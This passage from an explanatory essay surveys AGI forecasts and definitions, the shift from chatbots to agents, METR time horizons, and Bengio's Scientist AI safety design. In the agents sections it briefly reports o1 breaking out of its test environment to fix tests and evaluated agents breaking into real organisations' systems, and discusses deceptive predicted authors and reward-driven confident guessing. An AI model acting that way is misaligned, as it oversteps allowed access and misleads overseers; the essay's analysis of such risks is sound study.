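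One way to judge how far to trust these medians is to check how accurate past AI forecasts have been. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared error of a forecast. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reviewed the site's resolved questions about AI and discusses a score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions, which beats guessing, but not by much. It found better performance on questions about dates and quantities, and judged the forecasts useful though imperfect. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

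The same checklist also produces different dates on different sites. Manifold, where people bet with play money, hosts a copy of the harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has shown an expected date in 2036. This date may differ from Metaculus's partly because it is an average, and a few people betting on the 2080s can push an average years later without moving the median.

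### From weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle

Two other Metaculus questions ask how long it will take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett), which opened in May 2020, asks about the first superintelligent oracle, while *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks about the first superintelligent AI.

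casens set a very wide test. The system must be able to do any task that people could do in 2021, at least as well as the best people in that field, either by itself or through other machines that it designs. The tasks include professional sport and cooking as well as discoveries that could have won a Nobel prize. An oracle needs none of the physical skills. Together the two questions come close to asking how much longer it takes to get from superhuman answers to superhuman everything.

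casens's test is lower in one respect than most definitions of superintelligence, since the machine has only to equal the best humans. Genewein and colleagues would want it to outperform tens of thousands of experts working together. On the other hand, their definition concerns cognitive work, and a machine could meet it without ever learning to play football.

In September 2024, Metaculus forecasters expected the oracle 20.8 months after weak AGI and the superintelligent AI 48 months after it. By late October 2025, the medians were 22.4 and 32.6 months. The gap between the two had shrunk from 27 months to 10, almost entirely because forecasters expected the superintelligent AI sooner after weak AGI. On 26 October 2026, the median for the superintelligent AI was 28.1 months.

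The medians alone give a misleading impression of precision. The quartiles, in months after weak AGI, are very wide:

| Target and date of forecast | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, December 2024 | 4.5 | 19.7 | 119 |
| Superintelligent AI, November 2024 | 12.1 | 42.2 | 142 |
| Oracle, October 2025 | 5.0 | 22.4 | 159 |
| Superintelligent AI, October 2025 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 135 |
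| Superintelligent AI, October 2026 | 8.5 | 28.1 | 117 |

In October 2026, the forecasters gave even odds that the superintelligent AI would arrive between about eight months and almost ten years after weak AGI. In March 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 14.6% chance that the gap between weak AGI and the oracle would be more than 30 years, and a 3.1% chance that it would be less than about a day. That July, they gave a 12.1% chance that the gap between weak AGI and the superintelligent AI would be more than 50 years.

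The ten-month difference in October 2025 is only weak evidence that AI will learn to answer questions first and to do everything else a bit less than a year later. That order is a reasonable guess about why the oracle's median is earlier.

The forecasts are inconsistent if both questions demand the same quality of answers. In that case, any machine that met casens's test could also do the oracle's job, so the oracle's ability could not arrive later, and every quartile for the oracle should be at or below the one for the superintelligent AI. That was true in late 2024, but in October 2025 the upper quartile was 159 months for the oracle and 135 for the superintelligent AI. Perhaps some forecasters think that a "superintelligent" oracle has to beat the best humans by a wide margin, which would make it the harder target in that one respect. Or the two groups of forecasters may hold different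 views, as 240 people had answered one question and 332 the other.

Combining medians can also put the milestones in an implausible order. Adding 28.1 months to the October 2026 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030 for superintelligent AI, but the median for the first *general* AI system was November 2030. Taken literally, these dates mean that a machine able to do anything a human can do would arrive ten months before one able to assemble a model car and pass some exams.

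Much of this probably comes from the arithmetic. Suppose a project has two stages, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years, independently of the other. Each stage has a median of 2 years, and the two medians add up to 4. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18, with a median of 10. When delays can be very long, the median of the total can be much later than the sum of the medians. The Metaculus distributions have such long tails, so January 2030 is almost certainly too early as a summary of what the forecasters believe. Subtracting one median from another doesn't generally give the median gap either, so the ten months are not a forecast of the time between the oracle and the other machine.

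The interval also depends on when the weak AGI question resolves. Suppose a model that could pass all four weak tests appears in 2026, nobody runs the Atari test until 2028, and superintelligence arrives in 2030. The official interval would be two years, even though the two systems appeared four years apart. A short median on these questions may therefore partly reflect an expectation that the weak AGI question will resolve late. That would be a reason for caution in using the median to argue about how much warning people would have.

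The two questions support fairly modest conclusions. Forecasters have consistently given the oracle the lower median, and in both cases they put most of their probability within about a decade of weak AGI. They also leave a substantial chance that the wait will last a generation or more.

### A panel's agreement and an automated coder

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is based on a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The institute's standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction, took part. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding in a different way from Metaculus'. It doesn't require a robot to build a car, but the AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation,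 such as law, accounting and programming.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, at some time before 2100, that such a system exists. *If* that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. People could easily quote 2050 as the year by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not, but the condition matters. For someone who holds both median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

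0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

That person's overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, some time after 2050.

Asking what the panel will agree on avoids the need for a checklist, but it makes the result depend on opinion. If experts raise their standards as the machines improve, they could postpone AGI even if technical progress has not slowed. The panel's questions have also caused confusion about how to report the answers. The discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a post presenting the panel, records a complaint by the blogger titotal about an earlier question on scenarios for 2030. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. The Institute had reported this as an ordinary probability and later corrected the wording. The two are different because someone can be sure that 23%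 of the panel will choose "rapid" and also be sure that those panellists will be wrong.

The Institute's result also shows that definitions don't fully explain the differences in dates. HLMI should be the harder target, because it covers physical tasks and the machine must be cheaper than every worker. Yet the AI Impacts surveys put it at 2047 and then 2042, earlier than the Institute's experts put a definition that includes no physical work. That gap must come from who was surveyed and the form of the question. Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, at the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates.

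*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the small forecasting group AI Futures, starts with a much narrower milestone on the way to superintelligence, the "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the programming involved in AI research much faster than a company's best engineer and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The group has since also used the term "automated coder" for a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Neither milestone requires skill in other fields, such as law or plumbing, so neither amounts to AGI by any of the definitions above.

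AI Futures cares about coding because automating it might lead to superintelligence. In the scenario, the superhuman coder leads to a superhuman AI researcher and then to superintelligence, all within 2027, because each system speeds up the work on the next. This is close to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and has a similar weakness. The later steps come quickly only if faster coding removes most of the delay in research. If experiments take most of the time, even instant programming would save little.

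The scenario's few months from superhuman coder to superintelligence are much shorter than the 28-month median on Metaculus, but the two intervals start from different points. A machine that passes the weak checklist may still be a mediocre programmer, whereas the superhuman coder is already better than anyone at the work that is supposed to produce its successor. The 2027 date also isn't comparable with a survey median, because it comes from a single scenario that was presented with a great deal of uncertainty.

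| Definition | Threshold | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (*AI 2027*) | Better, faster and cheaper than the best engineers at coding for AI research | 2027 (a scenario's date, not a median) |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Typed Turing test, pronoun puzzles, SAT mathematics and an Atari game | September 2027 (forecast of October 2026) |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | Two-hour Turing test, model car, academic questions and programming problems | November 2030 (forecast of October 2026) |
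| Superintelligent oracle (Metaculus) | Superhuman answers to questions | 22.4 months after weak AGI (forecast of October 2025) |
| Superintelligent AI (Metaculus) | Any human task, at least as well as the best people | 28.1 months after weak AGI (forecast of October 2026) |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 (survey of 2023); 2042 (survey published in 2026) |
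| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 (survey of 2026) |
| Full automation of labour (AI Impacts) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 (survey of 2023) |

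## Language models and the first claims of weak AGI (2020 to 2024)

Before 2020, people could usually classify existing AI systems as narrow rather than general. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced that year, was hard to classify. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of a text, yet it could translate, summarise, answer trivia questions and write passable news stories, often after seeing just a few examples of the task. Its abilities were also uneven. In OpenAI's tests, it added two-digit numbers correctly every time but five-digit numbers only about one time in ten.

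*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) attributes this unevenness to the task language models learn, which is predicting likely text. They do better when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text. One test used rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4, GPT-3's successor, decoded about half of the messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words, although the rule was the same. The paper also describes as remarkable the fact that a next-word predictor can decode the cipher at all.

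The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) writes that the original ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was below human level in most ways but clearly "general" in a way that earlier AI systems had not been. It could only answer, which made it the first general-purpose oracle to reach millions of people. Unlike the superintelligent oracles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued about, it often made mistakes in arithmetic.

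### What *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* tested

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which describes their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, the model's developer. The researchers claimed that the model could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of an AGI, by which they meant a system at human level. The Decoder reported that they saw GPT-4 as only the first step towards such systems.

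Bubeck and colleagues made little use of standard benchmarks because, as Roland explains in an essay on the paper, a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen the questions already. Instead, they made up unusual tasks and judged GPT-4's answers themselves, often comparing them with ChatGPT's. They asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many primes. After exploring the rooms of a text adventure, it could draw a map of them. They also tested whether it could work out what the people in a story believed, and whether it would use a calculator or a search engine if the prompt offered one.

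The paper also reports failures. Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 arithmetic problems such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, with numbers from 0 to 9, and it got only 58% right when it had to answer immediately. When they told it to write out the intermediate steps, it got every problem right, even with numbers up to 40. They attributed the errors to a lack of planning. GPT-4 produces its answer one piece at a time and can't go back to revise it, so it has nowhere to keep the intermediate results, 28 and 64, unless it writes them down. They said GPT-4 also lacked long-term memory, continual learning and a reliable way to judge how confident it should be.

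Choosing tasks by hand and judging the answers by eye makes it easy to be impressed. The proof about prime numbers appears in many textbooks, so the rhyming version mainly shows that GPT-4 could put a familiar text into verse. A harder test would ask the model to prove or refute slightly altered statements, some of them made false by the change.

In a post that Communications of the ACM reprinted, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the claim silly because it was so open to interpretation that a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. His more serious complaint was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had solved a new problem or remembered one from its training. He added that OpenAI had begun to train on its users' experiments, so even a newly invented test might soon become part of the training data.

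*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* says that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done and argued only over whether it counted as general intelligence. That is true of part of the dispute, but if nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a task was new to the model, its ability to generalise is also in doubt, and agreeing on a definition would not resolve that doubt.

### The comparison with ENIAC

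That October, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further than Bubeck and colleagues. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they argued that models such as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Norvig had co-written the AI textbook with the very wide definition of an agent.

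Their argument depends on tasks that nobody planned for. A narrow system does what its engineers trained it to do, whether that is one task or twenty. Through in-context learning, a language model can attempt any task that a user can describe, even one that was not in its training data. Their example is "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters. The models were also general in that they covered many topics and languages and, increasingly, handled images and sound as well as text.

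Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable and had very little memory, but its operators could program it with loops and conditions, which made it useful for many kinds of calculation. Historians now call it the first general-purpose electronic computer, and the two writers expected people to look back on the 2023 models in the same way. The Decision Management Community's *Peter Norvig* quotes him as saying more briefly that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived".

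They admitted that the models invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but they didn't think such mistakes showed that an ability was missing altogether. They cited work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on how all-or-nothing scoring hides gradual progress. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, so the chance that the whole answer is right is p⁵. At p = 0.6, the model gets about 8% of its answers right and seems unable to do arithmetic. At p = 0.95, it gets 77% right and seems to have suddenly learned how. Even if the improvement is gradual, the first model is still too unreliable for someone who needs the correct answer.

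### Breadth without reliability or lasting memory

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of moving the goalposts. Marcus's definition requires an AGI to be flexible, general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a person. The models of 2023 couldn't reliably count, multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained all three. Marcus and Davis also consulted Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, and took his answer as agreement that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had lowered the standard for AGI.

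They added that many things are useful beyond their original purpose without being intelligent, such as the World Wide Web, which its inventor meant for sharing scientific papers. This comparison doesn't work very well, because people use the Web for many tasks, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were talking about tasks that the model itself performs.

The point about reliability is stronger, and it also shows a weakness in the ENIAC comparison. A computer is general in a fairly exact sense: with enough time and storage, it can carry out any calculation that a person can write as a program, and a slow machine eventually gets the same result as a fast one. A chatbot that often multiplies wrongly does not become right if the user waits longer. Its range of tasks therefore depends on how many errors the user will tolerate, which isn't true of a computer in the same way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig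 claimed that the models were competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can pose in words and score. Marcus and Davis denied this and listed counterexamples, such as cross-examining a hostile witness.

In-context learning also lasts only as long as the conversation. The prompt changes what the model does next but leaves its stored parameters untouched, so what it learned about equiantonyms in one conversation is not available in the next. An employee who had to relearn the job every morning would be of limited use, even if they learned it quickly. The software researcher Andy Matuschak accepted this objection but still called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", because on almost any short intellectual task it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. He also thought it had almost met Metaculus's test for weakly general AI, with the video game as the main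 obstacle.

Matuschak's phrase describes a first-generation AGI well. It implies breadth and modest skill, with lasting memory and speed to come in later versions. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses a similar term, "Embryonic AGI", for the lowest of its three levels, and places the best systems of the time at that level.

### The levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues published their levels of AGI the month after Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's ENIAC essay. They too considered generality crucial, but they thought a system also had to perform its tasks well. Their grid grades systems by performance and classifies them as narrow or general.

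| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
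| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be superintelligence |

A general system gets the highest level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at only some tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them "Emerging AGI". They suggested that developers publish each model's levels on different tasks, because a single grade hides the differences. The order in which a model gains its skills could also matter for safety, for example if it learned a great deal of chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics.

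Rival definitions of AGI also fall at different levels of the grid. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's belongs at Emerging, Legg's and many older definitions belong at Competent, and the one in OpenAI's charter fits Exceptional better. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) warned in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that companies and governments were making important decisions based on a term whose meaning was still hotly debated.

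The grid compares Emerging systems with unskilled people but Competent systems with skilled adults, so "Emerging AGI" covers a very wide range of ability. A system that did better than 45% of working lawyers, programmers and translators, and about as well in every other field, could transform the economy, yet it would get the same grade as ChatGPT in 2023.

Morris and colleagues point out that it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it has reached it. To show that it falls short, a tester only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't, as Marcus and Davis did with chess and multiplication. But the system has to pass a broad set of tasks, including new ones that testers keep adding, before they can conclude that it has reached the level. Eventually the remaining failures may be so unusual that they no longer matter in practice.

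### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately, by how a person and a system share the work. The last column gives the general system they thought would probably make each arrangement practical.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | General system needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | The person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | None; a competent narrow system is enough |
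| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a person asks | Summarising a set of documents | Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does smaller parts | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

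A superintelligent oracle would be at the top of the performance scale but only at level 2 for autonomy, because it does substantial work only when someone asks. ChatGPT was at the same autonomy level in 2023 when it summarised documents. An oracle limited to one subject would instead be in the narrow column, near AlphaFold.

Morris and colleagues list too much trust and targeted manipulation among the risks of a consultant, but they list misalignment and concentration of power only for the fully autonomous agent. An oracle could still be dangerous. They also expect extreme risks to emerge mainly at the two highest performance levels, where a system might deceive the people operating it. And if a government carried out every plan an oracle gave it, the oracle would in practice be leading the work, as a level 4 system does.

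### Generality in degrees

The grid has five grades of AI performance but only two of generality, so it treats a system as either narrow or general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between them, for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across several fields. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel regard the grid as a valuable starting point, but they object that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels above zero:

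| Level | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different fields | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Most fields of human cognitive work | None given |
| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None given |

This scale distinguishes between systems that the grid groups together. AlphaGo and a driverless car are both narrow, but driving involves many more kinds of task than playing Go. The scale also allows for systems between a chatbot that can handle several fields and a system that could do most human cognitive work. Much of the argument about AGI concerns systems in that range.

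Its weakness is that it doesn't specify how well a system must perform. G.3 is named for "mastery" of several fields, and ChatGPT-3.5 qualifies, but someone who required the work of a median professional might give it G.1 or no level. Morris and colleagues' definition already avoids the yes-or-no problem, because a range of tasks can be wider or narrower, and only the columns of their table are all-or-nothing. The two approaches would combine well if each level of generality included a percentile, such as "most fields, at the 50th percentile of skilled adults".

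### The ratings after 2023

Morris and colleagues have not announced a higher rating for any later model. They revised the paper in 2025 and renamed "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", but every general level above Emerging is still marked "not yet achieved". The revised text also still dates its assessment of the chatbots to September 2023 and names the same models, so the rating looks more like one carried over from the earlier version than a judgement on the models of 2025. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the rating to mean that even the update found no competent AGI, which may be reading too much into it.

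Several of the same researchers published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026. It proposes giving each system a profile across ten mental abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, instead of a single level. The profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems, so it doesn't give any real model a new grade. It also finds large gaps in the existing tests of learning, attention and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

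The new framework's 2026 profiles also change the comparison group from adults with the relevant skill to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most of those adults can't program, so a system could outscore 90% of them at programming and still be worse than the median programmer. A high percentile on the new profiles therefore wouldn't by itself make a system "Competent" on the old scale.

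## From answering questions to acting (2022 to 2026)

The chatbots of 2022 could only answer questions. By late 2024 developers were using similar models to edit files, run code and operate web browsers. To turn a chatbot into an agent, developers need only add a program that runs the model's text as commands, although a better model makes the agent more capable.

### A loop around a language model

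Developers call such a program a scaffold. It repeats four steps:

1. It sends the model the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model outputs text, which may include a command such as "open the file budget.csv".
3. The scaffold runs the command.
4. It adds the result to the record and starts again, unless the model's text marks the task as finished.

Lassiter and Bent use the term "tool call" for a response that makes a tool run. The model still continues a text, as it did when it was a chatbot. A person could do the scaffold's job by typing in each command and pasting back the result, and the model would then be an oracle whose user carries out every command.

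The goal can also come from the prompt. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people can use a model in a goal-directed way even if it was trained only to predict text. If the prompt describes someone with a goal, the model continues with what that person would probably write next.

In *ReAct* (2022), Yao and colleagues showed how little it takes to get a language model to act. They gave an existing model a handful of worked examples and some commands for searching Wikipedia, and it could then look up facts before answering. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that if question-answering models become good planners before anyone builds agents from them, those agents will have that skill from the start.

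A model needs no extra ability to act as an agent, but it does need more to be a useful one. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently. An oracle that writes out all ten steps in a single answer has no chance to retry, so it completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If an agent sees the result of each step, notices every failure and retries the failed step once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 90%. Even with these retries, the agent would complete a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time.

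### Gwern's two reasons

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicted this change in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written partly as a reply to Karnofsky's case for tools. Gwern argued that people would keep turning tools into agents because agents are more useful and because acting helps a system learn.

Agents are more useful because people seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver who asks for directions would usually rather be driven there. A person who approves every step also limits the speed of the whole process. If that person accounts for a fraction h of the time, no improvement in the machine can make the process more than 1/h times faster. Suppose an assistant takes 10 seconds to write a command, and a programmer then takes 50 seconds to read and run it. Making the assistant ten times faster cuts the total from 60 seconds to 51, while removing the programmer cuts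 it to 10.

Human checks may also stop being worth the delay. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first the people chose most of the moves, and later they picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, sometimes just a misplaced click.

The argument about learning is that a learner can need far less data if it chooses what to test. Suppose a drug becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 1 gram, and a learner has to find that dose to within a thousandth of a gram. It needs roughly a thousand test results if the doses are chosen at random. A learner that picks each dose can test the middle of the remaining range every time and needs only ten results, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern cites theoretical results of this kind, as well as AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting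 human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself.

But many of the "actions" on Gwern's list happen inside the computation, such as choosing which part of the input to focus on or which examples to train on. AlphaGo played its games against itself on a simulated board. A system could make all these choices and still only give people answers. The argument shows that learners benefit from making choices, but not that they need to act on the world.

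The prediction about usefulness has held up well. Somebody reportedly connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of getting access in June 2020. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

The evidence on how models learn best is mixed. GPT-3 got its breadth from predicting a fixed collection of text, the passive kind of learning that Gwern expected other methods to outperform. Since 2024, however, developers have made large gains in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct solutions. It seems to account for much of the later improvement on long problems, though most of the models' breadth seems to come from prediction.

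*Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same theme, argues that a tool asked for the best plan would count itself among its owner's resources, so the best plan might be one that the AI carries out itself. A person would still have to accept the plan, because it is only text. In practice, people chose to let AIs carry out plans without needing an AI to recommend it.

### How long a task agents can finish

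METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures agents by their *time horizon*. This is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR runs agents on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that amounts to

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the chance of success is 50%.

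| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The time horizon grew about 200-fold in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, although the basic loop stayed the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every six months or slightly longer since 2019.

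The GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures predate a March 2026 correction to METR's method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks mostly involve software and have results that a program can score, so the time horizons may not carry over to messier work.

A 50% success rate is also low for most jobs. With b = 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would reach 80% only on tasks of up to 3 hours, and 95% only on tasks of up to about 38 minutes. Someone who has to check everything the agent does may care more about the 38-minute figure.

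### Predictors, characters and reinforcement

An agent can act without having aims of its own. The pseudonymous writer janus made the best-known case for this view of language models in *Simulators* (2022). On this view, a model trained only to predict text is more like the laws of physics than a person. It can produce a character who pursues a goal without pursuing that goal itself, just as gravity affects where a thrown ball lands without having a target. For example, a good prediction of a con man's story includes his lies.

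Such a model isn't quite an oracle either. When the prompt looks like a forum full of ill-informed people, the model's most likely answer to a question is an ill-informed one, even if it could answer correctly when the prompt looks like a textbook.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asked how to get useful work out of a predictor safely. One could give it the opening of an excellent research paper and let it predict the rest. Their worry is that the model might predict that an AI wrote the paper. Suppose AIs write 1% of papers but are 1,000 times as likely as people to write one this good. The chance that an AI wrote it is then

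(0.01 × 1,000) ÷ (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) ≈ 91%.

If the predicted author is a deceptive AI, an accurate prediction will contain its deceptions. Asking for better work makes this problem worse.

Reinforcement learning further changes how a model answers. In a common method, developers reward the model for answers that human raters like and penalize it for moving too far from its original predictions. In the ideal result, each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and the probabilities are then rescaled to total 1. Suppose a model admits uncertainty 70% of the time and guesses confidently the other 30%, and raters give the guess one extra point. After training, the model guesses 54% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.2. As the penalty weakens, the model goes from largely predicting what people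 write to mostly giving the answers that raters reward.

With the loop and such rewards, a system can meet the three conditions for having aims about the world, which an oracle might not meet. The loop gives it options with outside effects, text prediction gives it much of a model of those effects, and rewards for results can make it choose steps because of those effects. This doesn't prove that any particular agent has lasting goals. *If Anyone Builds It* cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and in 2026 agents under evaluation broke into real organisations' systems. The o1 case shows persistence at an assigned task, but it is weaker evidence for a goal that outlasts the task.

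### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to keep the predictor and leave out this kind of reinforcement. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes him as impressed and alarmed by ChatGPT. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the means to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence, but very little means to act and no preference among outcomes.

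Its *world model* proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. It weights each theory by

2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory),

so short theories that fit well count most. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, the lengths depend on the language, and Bengio and colleagues leave that choice open.

The *inference machine* then answers questions with probabilities, by averaging over the theories:

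P(answer | question) = Σ weight of theory × P(answer | question, theory),

with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Nobody could work through every theory, so a neural network approximates the sum. Suppose one theory, with weight 0.75, gives a new drug a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and another, with weight 0.25, gives it 60%. The average is 16.5%. A system that relied only on the leading theory would report 2%.

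The design also separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true". A chatbot learns what people are likely to say about a drug, including its makers' advertising claims. The Scientist AI would treat an advertisement as an event to explain, and the drug's effectiveness as only one possible cause.

Several features are meant to keep the system from having aims of its own. It trains on fixed data, keeps no memory between questions and has one correct probability to give for each question, so it has no room to choose an answer for its effects. If a question's premise is impossible, the conditional probability becomes 0 ÷ 0 and any answer fits, so a guardrail should reject such questions. To deal with self-fulfilling predictions, a user can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. Bengio and colleagues also expect theories with a hidden agenda to end up with less weight, because ten extra bits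 of description divide a theory's prior weight by 1,024. This helps only if the agenda makes the theory longer without improving its fit to the data.

### LawZero's safety argument

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation that August, and by February 2026 LawZero had about 30 staff. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and testing core components at scale.

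Its main result that summer was theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require that training never select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Outcomes observed after release may enter the data for a later training run, but only as facts to explain. They then prove that, at every stage of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

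Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, and the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor monitoring a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^(−20,000).

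They call this number illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single fault could cause all 10,000 errors, for example if the predictor always underrated gradual harm. If one predictor in a million had that fault, R would be at least one in a million, however many users there were. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that tests could show that R is too large but couldn't certify that it is small.

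Another gap is that small risks can add up over many answers. The system withholds any answer that it expects to raise the log-odds of a disaster by more than a set limit. If that limit is 0.01 and the increases add up, 500 answers could multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148, turning a risk of 1 in 10,000 into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must separately check or assume the safety of the whole series, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers.

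The 2026 paper sets requirements for sorting claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. As of July 2026, LawZero had a detailed design and a conditional safety argument, with tests of the main assumptions still listed as future work.

### Usefulness, competition and the missing wrapper

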